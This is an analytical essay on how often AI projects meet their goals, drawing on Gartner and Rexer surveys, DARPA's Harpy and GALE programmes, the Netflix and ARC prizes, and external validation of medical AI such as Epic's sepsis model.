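Rexer Analytics runs the best-known survey of people who build models. Its 2023 edition mostly covers the older kind of machine learning, such as models that predict which customers will leave, and is now mainly of historical interest. Siegel reports in *Survey* that 32% of data scientists said their models usually got deployed. For models meant to enable a new process or capability, only 22% said they usually got deployed, and 43% said that at least four in five never did.

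The gap between 32% and 22% matters because ambitious announced goals are more like projects that aim at something new than like updates of existing models. Siegel helped write the questions and sells a book on how to get models deployed, though Rexer runs the survey without corporate sponsors. In the survey, only 48% of the data scientists worked where the organisation always or mostly measured how its projects performed, so people elsewhere who answer surveys about benefits are often guessing.

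Gartner's (2026) survey comes closest to grading projects against their goals. In late 2025, Gartner questioned 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a company's computer systems running. They reported that 28% of their AI use cases fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment and that 20% failed outright, which leaves 52% in between. A reporter could accurately write that 72% of the use cases fell short or that 80% avoided failure.

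The same press release also gives the share of leaders with at least one failed use case, 57%. This is compatible with the 20% failure rate. If a leader has four use cases, each with an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. An article that quoted the 57% as a project failure rate would nearly triple the real rate.

These leaders were judging projects in their own departments, and nobody checked their expectations against documents from the start of each project, so a leader who had lowered expectations along the way could report full success. The results also cover only one department's work, where much of the success came from mature uses such as handling IT help desk requests.

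Gartner (2026) published a broader survey in September, with 1,303 respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. An organisation with one very profitable system in one department would fall into the other 78%, so the figure measures how widely companies use AI rather than how often projects succeed.

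In the same survey, companies that Gartner calls high performers reported positive returns in 81% of their AI initiatives, one of the highest success rates in this literature. But Gartner defines high performers partly as companies that regularly assess their initiatives and move money away from the weak ones or end them. If such a company started ten initiatives, five succeeded, and it cancelled four of the five failures, six would still be running. Counting only those six, its success rate would be 5 out of 6, or 83%, although half of what it started failed. Gartner doesn't explain how respondents treated cancelled initiatives.

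In this survey, 44% of leaders pursued automated code generation, one of the most popular uses of AI in IT, and 23% reported positive returns from it. The press release doesn't make clear whether the 23% is a share of all leaders or only of those who pursued code generation. If it is a share of all leaders, about half of those who pursued it reported positive returns (23/44 = 52%). Otherwise, fewer than a quarter did.

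Gartner earns its money by selling research, advice and conferences to companies worried about failed AI projects. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* lists reasons for failure alongside an invitation to "talk to us". An advisory firm benefits most from results that are alarming but fixable. This is a reason to check the sample and wording behind the headline, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Gartner has published flattering figures as well.

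When a survey counts companies, the success rate it implies for projects can fall anywhere in a wide range. In a survey of 3,235 senior leaders by the consultancy Deloitte, which Sneider also lists, 25% of organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production. The average share across all organisations could therefore be anywhere from 10% to nearly 55%. It would be 10% if those organisations moved exactly 40% of their pilots and the rest moved none, and nearly 55% if they moved every pilot and the rest moved just under 40%.

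The more direct estimates of how many AI projects are deployed are around one half. Gartner (2022) found that on average 54% of AI projects moved from pilot to production, compared with 53% in its 2019 survey, and Dataconomy reported 48% for 2024. The best available figure for projects that fully met financial expectations is the 28% from infrastructure departments. Both one half and 28% are more defensible starting points than 5% or 15%, but neither comes from a random sample of projects.

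### Whether AI projects fail more often than other IT projects

RAND's researchers write, in the same sentence as the 80% figure, that AI projects fail at twice the rate of information technology (IT) projects without AI. That would put the failure rate of ordinary IT projects at about 40%, but other estimates are much higher. The blog post *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) cites a rule of thumb that up to 70% of company IT projects fail in some way. Twice 70% would be 140%, so the two claims can't both be true under one definition of failure.

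The record looks even worse for large projects. The same post gives a success rate of 6.4% for US federal IT projects between 2003 and 2012 with labour costs of at least $10 million. Most AI pilots are far smaller, so comparing them with these projects would be unfair.

Overruns are a better basis for comparison than failure rates, and Kahneman and Tversky suggested using them to compare projects in different technologies. The post quotes McKinsey's finding that large IT projects run 45% over budget on average and deliver 56% less value than predicted. Suppose a company budgets $10 million for a new system and expects $20 million in benefits. At those averages, the system costs $14.5 million and brings in $8.8 million, so a planned gain of $10 million becomes a loss of $5.7 million. But the company uses the system every day, so a survey of only whether projects reached production would count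 it as a success.

None of the AI surveys above reports budgets and benefits in this way, so they can't show that AI projects do worse than ordinary IT projects. The claim that they fail twice as often has no better support than the 80% figure it accompanies. The IT figures do show that disappointing returns were common before companies began using AI. A forecaster who blames every failed AI project on the weakness of AI will therefore include some failures that would have happened with any new software.

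### What practitioners blame

A forecaster who expects AI systems to keep improving needs to know how many failures better systems would prevent. RAND's interviews are the most useful source on this, even though they can't provide a failure rate. Its researchers sorted the causes into five groups:

- Leaders misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve, or underestimate the time and money needed to prepare the data.
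- Technical staff pursue interesting technology instead of the problem in front of them.
- The organisation lacks suitable data.
- It has invested too little in the infrastructure needed to manage data and run models.
- The task is beyond what current AI can do.

Only the last group of causes is entirely about the model's abilities. Data problems are partly about them, since a newer model can succeed with fewer or messier examples than an older one needed, but no model can use records that a company never kept. The remaining causes are organisational, and a better model would not fix most of them. RAND therefore advises leaders to commit each product team to one problem for at least a year. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* adds that agile development, in which programmers work in short, fixed cycles, is often a poor fit for AI projects.

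The choice of interviewees may have tilted these findings. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most were engineers without management roles. They may see their managers' mistakes more clearly than their own. Managers give more weight to the technology's limits. The infrastructure leaders in Gartner's survey most often saw failures in systems meant to repair faults automatically and in agents that managed whole workflows. They had expected more than the tools could reliably do on complex, unpredictable work. Among leaders who had suffered setbacks, 38% also blamed persistent skills gaps, and 38% of leaders named poor or scarce data as a direct cause of failure.

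NANDA's evidence on causes is mixed, although the report presents it as clear. The summary names learning as the core barrier, meaning that the tools don't retain feedback or adapt, which is a limit on what the tools can do. Later, the report names organisational design as the dominant barrier. Respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools first and the quality of the model's output second, but that ranking shows how often people mentioned each barrier, not how many pilots it stopped. The two can also be connected, because staff may be unwilling to use a tool that gives poor answers.

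The popular claim that projects fail when executives lose interest has the same problem. According to Sneider, Pertama Partners reports that 68% of AI projects with sustained executive support succeeded, against 11% of those that lost it. Support probably helps, but executives also withdraw it from projects that are already going badly, so some of the lost support will be a result of failure rather than its cause.

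In the available figures, the share of projects reaching production stayed close to one half from 2019 to 2024. If weak models were the main obstacle, that share should have risen as models improved. Organisational obstacles would explain why it didn't, but so would companies attempting harder projects. A company that used machine learning to sort invoices in 2019 may since have moved on to agents that answer customers' complaints, and it could still fail half the time even though its systems do much harder work.

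## Research programmes with numerical targets and outside graders

Unlike most company surveys, research funders often record what a project originally promised, because they have to decide whether to keep funding it. They set a threshold before the work begins, and someone other than the developer usually scores the system at the end. Some funders also use go/no-go targets, numerical thresholds a team must reach for its funding to continue.

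These programmes and prize contests are the clearest cases in the record because the measure, threshold and test conditions are written down before anyone knows the result. They still need careful reading, because some graders are more independent than others and a funder, unlike the developer, can change the target.

### The speech-understanding targets of 1971

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. A study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell had proposed its targets. A system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with words run together as in ordinary talk. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words and had to keep errors of meaning below 10%, using at most about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

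The group also made the task easier by allowing a good microphone, some tuning to each speaker, an artificial grammar and a single narrow subject. Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, still calls the plan highly ambitious, because researchers had almost no experience with connected speech.

His group built a series of systems. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, got 31% of sentences completely right across a range of tasks, and Dragon got 49% in 1974. Harpy, which combined the best features of both, got 91% completely right in its 1976 test. Its score for getting the meaning right was higher, at 95%, because a system that mishears "a" as "the" can still fetch the right document. Harpy also needed about a tenth of the computing the target allowed.

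Part of the increase from 49% to 91% comes from the choice of task, because the earlier figures are averages over several tasks. Hearsay-I had already got 79% of sentences right on spoken chess moves, a task for which its developers had trained it carefully.

Harpy had three main competitors. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme reports that HWIM, built by the research company BBN, understood 44% of test sentences, and that a system from the System Development Corporation understood 24%. For the third, Carnegie Mellon's own Hearsay-II, Reddy reports a semantic error of 16%, which would be a miss, but later accounts put it at about 10%. So Harpy clearly met the target, Hearsay-II was borderline, and the other two missed by a wide margin. The success rate is therefore one out of one if we count programmes, but one or two out of four if we count systems.

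### How a restricted grammar helped Harpy

Harpy answered requests for documents, and users could only make requests that fitted its grammar. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but the grammar allowed an average of only about 33 of them at each point in a sentence. With 33 choices at each point, there are about 39 million possible five-word sentences. Allowing all 1,011 words at each point would give about 27 million times as many.

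The developers compiled the permitted sentences into one network in advance. The program then used beam search, which meant it searched for the path that best matched the sound and kept only the most promising candidates as it went. This approach would have been much harder to apply to free speech, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might say.

Hearsay-II gives the most direct evidence of how much the grammar mattered, because its developers tested it with two grammars. It got 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's simple grammar and 42% wrong with a more complex one, while semantic errors rose from 16% to 26%. All these error rates are probably too low, because the test used about 100 utterances from the training data. Grammar doesn't explain all the differences between systems, however. HWIM's grammar allowed almost 200 words at each point, compared with about 100 for the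 System Development Corporation's system, yet HWIM did better.

Harpy's accuracy also depended on whether it was tuned to the speaker and whether the speech came over a telephone. It got 2% of the digits wrong in spoken strings when it used sound patterns tuned to each speaker. With one set of patterns for 20 speakers, the error rate was 7%, and over a telephone it rose as high as 11%. If errors are independent, a system with a 2% error rate gets a seven-digit phone number right 87% of the time (0.98⁷), but one with an 11% error rate does so 44% of the time (0.89⁷).

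Harpy still met its goal on time, because the 1971 group had allowed a simple grammar and tuning for each speaker. Reddy adds that this was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. If he was right, a forecaster should not treat Harpy as typical of its period.

ARPA did not fund a successor when this programme ended, and returned to speech on a large scale only in the mid-1980s. Critics complained that the winning system knew almost nothing about language. The agency's next targets were closer to military use. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, they included understanding 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place, both in real time.

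Harpy's search technique, beam search, long outlasted the program's funding and remained the most widely used in the field for decades, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). Huang, Baker and Reddy also grade a forecast Reddy made in 1976, that a connected-speech system costing $20,000 would be possible within ten years. It took longer, but later systems were far cheaper and better than he had predicted, so the right grade is "met late". Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a commercial dictation program, took 15 years to develop. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) treats such long gaps between research and successful products as typical of AI. Someone who concluded from Harpy's 1976 result that useful dictation was close would have been wrong by about two decades.

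### GALE and the counting of edits

In 2005 DARPA launched Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), a programme to translate Arabic and Chinese speech and text into English and extract the important information. Its main targets were technical, but its call for proposals also included a goal about deployment and benefits: "eliminating the need for linguists and analysts" (quoted in *DARPA*, 2005, a Military.com article).

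DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, BBN and the research institute SRI International. Each year it could drop the worst team or end the whole programme. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* quotes John Makhoul, the head of BBN's team, calling such a rejection "unthinkable".

Olive, in *Language Research at DARPA*, a set of slides by GALE's manager, explains how the scoring worked. Human translators first produced a reliable English version. Editors then changed the machine's English until it had the same meaning, and the score was

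accuracy = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of words).

In Olive's example, a sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba needed 11 edits in 33 words, so its accuracy was 67%. One of the machine's errors was to place the killing in "the city of penalty". The score counts this about the same as a missing "your", although an intelligence analyst would care far more about the city. At 95% accuracy, a sentence of this length could still need one edit, and that edit could be to correct the city's name.

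The measure still has two strengths. Editors had to preserve meaning, not match the human translator's wording, so a machine lost nothing for a good paraphrase. *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* also shows that a separate government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, developed the test, so the teams did not grade themselves.

The first evaluation took place in June 2006. Bergstein (2006), reporting for the Associated Press, gives the BBN team's scores, shown here beside Olive's estimates of what systems could do before GALE:

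| Source material | Before GALE | First-year target | BBN, Arabic | BBN, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 55% | 75% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Speech | 35% | 65% | 69.4% | 67.1% |

BBN met all four targets after a large improvement, but its margins for text were tiny. The test contained dozens of documents. If there were 60 and their scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, the average would have a standard error of about 1.3 points (10/√60). A different selection of documents could easily have pushed the 75.2% score below its target. The teams also ran the test on their own computers under an honour system, although DARPA's judges did the scoring.

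DARPA took three months to announce which teams had passed, and by then all three had started the second year. Its director, Anthony Tether, and Olive decided that every team had made enough progress to continue. Bergstein writes that the results "largely met" the targets, which suggests that some scores fell short. If so, DARPA did not impose the penalty it had threatened when a team narrowly missed a target.

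From the second year, DARPA made the test harder by requiring a team to reach the target accuracy on a high percentage of documents, so good translations could no longer make up for bad ones. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* gives the third-year speech targets as 85% accuracy on 85% of the Arabic material and 80% on 80% of the Mandarin. Suppose a system scores 95% on seven Arabic recordings and 65% on three. Its 86% average would meet an 85% target under the old rule, but the system fails under the new one because only 70% of the recordings reach 85%.

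### The third phase and the final goal

BBN's team met the third-phase go/no-go targets in five of eight categories, according to *AGILE*, its report to DARPA (Makhoul 2010). The categories were newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversations, each in Arabic and Chinese. The team passed in all four Arabic categories. In Chinese it passed only for web text and "came close" in the other three. Its results were the best of any team in both languages.

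After studying the documents that failed, the team concluded that Chinese was much harder than Arabic to translate into English. Human translators had also been less accurate in Chinese, which helps explain the missed targets. A "no-go" result seems to have affected where the effort went more than whether it continued. Makhoul planned a special effort on Chinese for the fourth phase, and UPI (2009) reported a further $14 million for BBN's work on Arabic.

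Sources disagree about the final accuracy threshold. In slides, Olive promised 95% within five years. Bergstein gives 90% to 95% by 2010, and UPI gives at least 90%. Robinson, in *Soldiers Search Syntax*, gives 85% to 95% accuracy on 90% to 95% of documents. A system with 91% accuracy would meet only some of these thresholds.

DARPA dropped the 95% figure from its budget documents a year before it listed the target as achieved. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010) gives the plan for the 2011 fiscal year as reaching "ninety-five percent translation accuracy and distillation that exceeds human performance". (Distillation is GALE's term for finding and condensing relevant information.) DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A* (2011) repeats the plan without "ninety-five percent", and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A* (2012) lists the reworded target as achieved, again with no number.

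Without the number, it isn't clear whether "exceeds human performance" applies to translation or only to distillation. If it applies to translation, the new target could be easier than the old one, since human translators may not score 95% on this test. DARPA also softened the programme's purpose. In 2010 GALE was meant to "eliminate the need for translation and subject matter experts", but from 2011 it was meant to reduce the cost and effort of their work.

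The only final figures come from a magazine article, Boland's *Fighting Words*, which reports that the error rate for unstructured Arabic audio fell from 35% to 10% and that Chinese reached "similar numbers". A starting error rate of 35% means 65% accuracy, which was the first-year target for speech, but Olive had put accuracy before GALE at 35%. Either the comparison starts after the first year or somebody confused accuracy with error. The more detailed *Handbook of Natural Language Processing and Machine Translation*, edited by Olive, Christianson and McCary, doesn't resolve the discrepancy because it describes the programme at the end of its third year.

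If the 10% figure is right, GALE reached 90% on difficult Arabic material, the bottom of the range Bergstein gives. It probably missed its "ultimate" target of 95%, because the agency would have had good reason to publish that result. MADCAT, a sister programme for translating photographed and handwritten Arabic documents, was further behind. Boland puts its accuracy at 60% to 65% in the fourth of its five years, against a goal of 90%.

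### GALE's use in the field

The scores were also a poor guide to when the technology became useful. Robinson says US Central Command received about 5,000 Arabic articles a week, and machine translation let analysts pick out the roughly 300 that deserved a human translator. But Olive's slides give the same figures for May 2005, when he put the accuracy of text translation at 55%, a year before GALE's first evaluation. That was accurate enough for sorting, because a rough translation often shows what an article is about.

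The reduction did not eliminate the need for people. According to the slides, the Central Command operation grew from 2 staff before May 2004 to 19 in March 2006, including 4 linguists. It had read only English sources before, so cheaper translation seems to have created work that nobody had been doing. DARPA could rightly count a dozen deployed systems as a success, but they met a different goal from the one in its call for proposals.

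GALE concentrated on formal sources such as newspapers and broadcasts. Its successor, BOLT, took on informal conversation, email and messaging, which Boland describes as an entirely new and much harder task. Soldiers could not assume that a system with 90% accuracy on broadcasts would do nearly as well on text messages in dialect.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project is a useful contrast to programmes with numerical targets, because its main goals had none. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year project in 1982 to build machines that could reason, converse in ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. The project's engineers planned to do this by running logic programs, which derive answers from facts and rules, on many processors at once.

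The project produced working parallel computers and software for them. But the machines did not converse or reason in the general way that the early publicity had suggested, and they found few commercial users, partly because ordinary computers were improving quickly. Many observers called the project a failure, while its defenders pointed to the hardware and to the researchers it had trained.

Both sides could argue this way because "converse in ordinary language" has no threshold. Harpy answered spoken requests for documents in 1976, which counts as conversing under a generous reading, though nothing built in the 1980s came close under a strict one. The hardware goals were easier to grade, but they had excited few people outside the field. The project's central goal is therefore "not gradable", but it stays in the count, as other vague goals do.

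### The Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

A prize contest separates the developer from the grader even more clearly, because the organiser keeps the test answers secret and pays only for results. DARPA used prizes for its driverless-car races in the 2000s. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system, Cinematch.

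The measure was root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight, so two predictions that are each wrong by one star score better than one perfect prediction and one that is wrong by two. Cinematch's error on the test was 0.9525 stars, which put the threshold at 0.8572.

Thousands of teams entered. In 2009 an alliance called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with a score of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival alliance matched that score but submitted 20 minutes later. The winners met the goal nearly three years after it was announced, and no one disputed what the goal meant.

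Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The company had instead adopted two of the methods used by the team that won an interim prize in 2007 for improving on Cinematch by 8.43%. By 2012 Netflix was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming. DVD customers had to choose films days before they arrived, so they needed good predictions. Streaming customers could stop a film after five minutes and try another, and Netflix could learn from that.

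Netflix got much of the practical value before anyone reached its contest's target. Closing the last 1.6 percentage points took almost two more years and produced a system too complicated to be worth running. Netflix still obtained two useful methods and a great deal of research for little more than $1 million.

The ARC Prize, a more recent contest, uses puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 the organisers offered a grand prize for solving 85% of a hidden set. Programs had to run within a small computing budget and without internet access, which ruled out the largest commercial models.

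The best eligible score that year was about 54%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a different hidden set, using far more computing than the contest allowed. The claim "AI solves 85% of ARC puzzles" was then true, but the contest's goal remained unmet. The computing limit was part of that goal because Chollet's question was partly about efficiency. For a forecaster who only wanted to know whether machines could solve such puzzles, o3's score was enough.

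The organisers replaced the puzzles with a harder set in 2025. The best contest entry that year reached 24%, and the grand prize again went unclaimed, although by December commercial models running outside the contest's limits had passed 50% on the new puzzles. A grader has to treat the two versions separately, because the drop from 54% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 reflects a harder test rather than worse AI.

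### What a met target tells a forecaster

These targets were hard but achievable, partly by design. Newell, who chaired the 1971 study group, was at Carnegie Mellon, where Reddy's group built Harpy. People close to the research knew which concessions would make the goal achievable. Prem Natarajan, an executive at BBN, told Speech Technology that every DARPA project looks unrealistic at the start, challenging halfway through and like a significant accomplishment at the end. He was speaking for a company that had kept its contracts, but DARPA does have reason to choose such targets, since easy ones waste money and impossible ones give it no way to tell good teams from bad.

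Success rates from such programmes therefore don't carry over directly to goals that executives announce to investors. Nor do they show how often a typical team succeeds. If four independent teams each have a 25% chance of reaching a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. The advantage of having several teams is usually smaller than this, because teams share methods and tend to fail on the same problems. In GALE, for example, even the best team missed the Chinese targets in three of the four conditions. Still, a forecaster should decide whether the question is "Will anyone do this?" or "Will this developer do it?" before using a contest's success rate.

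Meeting a target is good evidence that a system can do the specified task under the specified conditions, which is more than most company announcements provide. It is much weaker evidence that people will use the system. Harpy met its target with a grammar that few users would have accepted, and Netflix did not deploy its winning system. A system can also be useful without meeting its target, as in GALE, where analysts benefited from translations well below the first-year target. To predict whether people will use a system, a forecaster needs to know what errors they can tolerate, what the system costs to run, and how different their speech, documents or customers are from those in the test.

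## How to check claimed accuracy in a new setting, with medical AI as the test case

Harpy and the GALE systems passed or failed tests arranged by one funder, so their scores don't show how well they would have worked on other people's recordings and documents. Medicine has better evidence on this question, partly because researchers test models on data from places or times not used to build them, which is called external validation. Medical researchers also register a clinical trial's main outcome in a public database before enrolling patients, which makes it hard to replace a disappointing outcome with a better one afterwards.

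Many of these tests report an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three sick patients score 8, 6 and 3, and four healthy ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. There are 12 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient who scored 8 outranks all four healthy patients, the one who scored 6 outranks three, and the one who scored 3 outranks two. The model ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

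An AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the model raises an alarm. If this model alerts doctors at a score of 6 or more, it catches two of the three sick patients and raises one false alarm. If it alerts them at 3 or more, it catches all three and raises two false alarms. A hospital has to choose between these, and it can't work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

### The Epic sepsis model

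Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63.

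The model raised an alert in 6,971 of those stays, and 843 of them involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had already acted in most of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by detecting what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and removed scores from after a clinician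 had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

Michigan's was one of several outside tests of the first model. Their AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A buyer who knew only the best or the worst result would have been badly misled about the others.

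Epic released a second version in 2022. It learns from each hospital's own past patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It also replaces billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites.

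This time the claim held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For each system they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
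|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Only Michigan's score fell below Epic's range, by 0.01. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But all four health systems had tuned the new model to their own records, so these results don't apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. Doctors were also seeing the new model's alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

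Even a model with an AUC of 0.92 raises many false alarms when the disease is rare. Out of 10,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 180 developed sepsis, and catching 60% of them means 108 correct alerts. The model also wrongly flagged about 4% of the other 9,820, or 393 people, so only about one in five flagged patients had sepsis.

The AUC also omits some patients. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches at most 42% of all sepsis cases there.

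By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic had therefore met any reasonable deployment goal with both versions, including the one that had performed poorly at Michigan. The 2026 study wasn't designed to measure whether the second version saves lives.

### How much accuracy radiology models lose

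Epic's first model could be an unusually bad case. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed published studies of deep-learning models that diagnose disease from medical images. They compared how 86 algorithms performed on the developers' own data and on outside data. Seventy (81%) did worse on the outside data, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10.

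About half of the algorithms would have done slightly worse by chance even if the outside data had been no harder, so the sizes of the drops are more informative than the 81% figure. Based on those sizes, a model with a claimed AUC of 0.90 has about an even chance of scoring 0.85 or less at a new hospital, and about a one in four chance of scoring 0.80 or less. This forecast is rough because the studies covered different diseases and used different measures of accuracy.

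Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with a larger or smaller loss of accuracy. A hospital therefore can't tell from reading about the models which ones will lose less accuracy, and has to run its own test.

Accuracy may drop more in new settings than published results show, since developers have little reason to publish a bad outside test. Some outside tests are also too easy. Pearson mentions a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*.

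Most published models had no outside test. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* found that 83 of 6,018 papers, or 1.4%, included one. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of papers from 2015 to 2019, found 77 of 535, or 14%. The tenfold difference probably comes from the denominators. The 6,018 looks like all the papers a search turned up, including irrelevant ones, while the 535 had passed a check for relevance. The 14% is therefore the better estimate for 2015 to 2019.

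A small drop in AUC can hide a change that matters to patients. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports an average AUC of 0.93 across studies that used the developers' own data and 0.90 across those that used outside data. But the models missed 11 of every 100 cancers in the first group and 17 in the second. False alarms were slightly rarer in the second group, so some of the extra misses may come from a stricter cut-off rather than a weaker model.

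### Why accuracy drops

A model's accuracy can change at a new hospital because the data are different. Patients may be older or sicker, and scanners may produce images with different contrast or resolution. In the 2026 sepsis study, 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay tends to be more complicated and harder to predict, which may be one reason the same software scored 0.90 at Emory and 0.82 at Michigan.

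Another cause is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training. Suppose a developer has four scans from each patient and randomly puts 80% of all scans into the training set and 20% into the test set. Each test scan then has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one other scan from the same patient in the training set. The model can get the answer right by recognising the patient from an old fracture or an implant, without learning anything about the disease. Copying rare cases to balance the data can cause a similar problem if the developer does it before dividing the scans, because copies of one image can end up in both sets. Gao recommends dividing the data first and keeping all of a patient's scans in one set.

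A model can also learn to tell hospitals apart. If most of the sick patients in a dataset come from a cancer centre and most of the healthy ones from a local clinic, it can score well by recognising which scanner produced each image. Its score will probably fall sharply at a hospital that uses one scanner for all patients.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If only the patients or equipment have changed, the original score was correct for the original hospital, and retraining on local data may restore much of the accuracy. Epic added local training to its new version but changed other things too, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from local training. If the cause is leakage, the original score was wrong even for the original hospital, so there is no lost accuracy to restore.

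### Why most published trials succeed

An accurate model may still not help patients. Researchers can test whether it does with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives care with AI and who receives the usual care. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published from 2018 to late 2023. The main outcome favoured AI in 70 of them (81%), of which 65 found a significant improvement and 5 found that AI was not unacceptably worse than the alternative.

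Lam, Cheung and colleagues found a similar rate, 77% of 39 trials, in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2022). They judged only about a fifth of those trials to have a low risk of bias, according to a 2026 review, *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*.

In Gartner's survey, infrastructure leaders said that 28% of their AI use cases fully met expectations. These trial success rates are nearly three times as high, but few medical AI systems ever reach a trial, so the gap doesn't show that AI works that much better in medicine. Han and colleagues point out that US regulators had approved or cleared nearly 300 AI devices, only a few of which had been through a trial. If developers start 100 projects, drop 80 after poor early tests, and take 20 to trial, where 16 succeed, the success rate is 80% of trials but 16%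 of projects. A company survey that asks about pilots includes many projects that a medical developer would have dropped before a trial.

Unpublished failures also inflate the 81% rate. An earlier review that Han and colleagues cite found 627 registered trials of AI technology but could readily identify only nine as published. Many of the other 618 were probably still running, but nobody knows how many failed, so a forecaster has to correct the 81% for selective reporting.

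The successes are not very independent of one another either. Of the 86 trials, 37 were in gastroenterology, and just four groups ran 24 of those. Nearly all of the 37 tested how well software helps doctors find or assess abnormalities on video from inside the gut. Someone forecasting a very different medical product has far fewer than 86 relevant cases.

Another common explanation is that trials measure detection, which is easier to improve than health. The trials in Han and colleagues' review don't support this as a reason for the high rate:

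| Main outcome | Trials | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or diagnostic accuracy | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |

Detection trials had the lowest success rate of the four groups, but many outcomes in the other groups also measure health only indirectly. Management of care, for example, includes the time diabetic patients spend with their blood sugar in the target range. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review of 54 trials, includes among its positive results a trial in which AI-tailored messages increased patients' daily steps by 19%, compared with 4% in the control group. These outcomes are worth measuring, but a trial can succeed on any of them without patients living longer.

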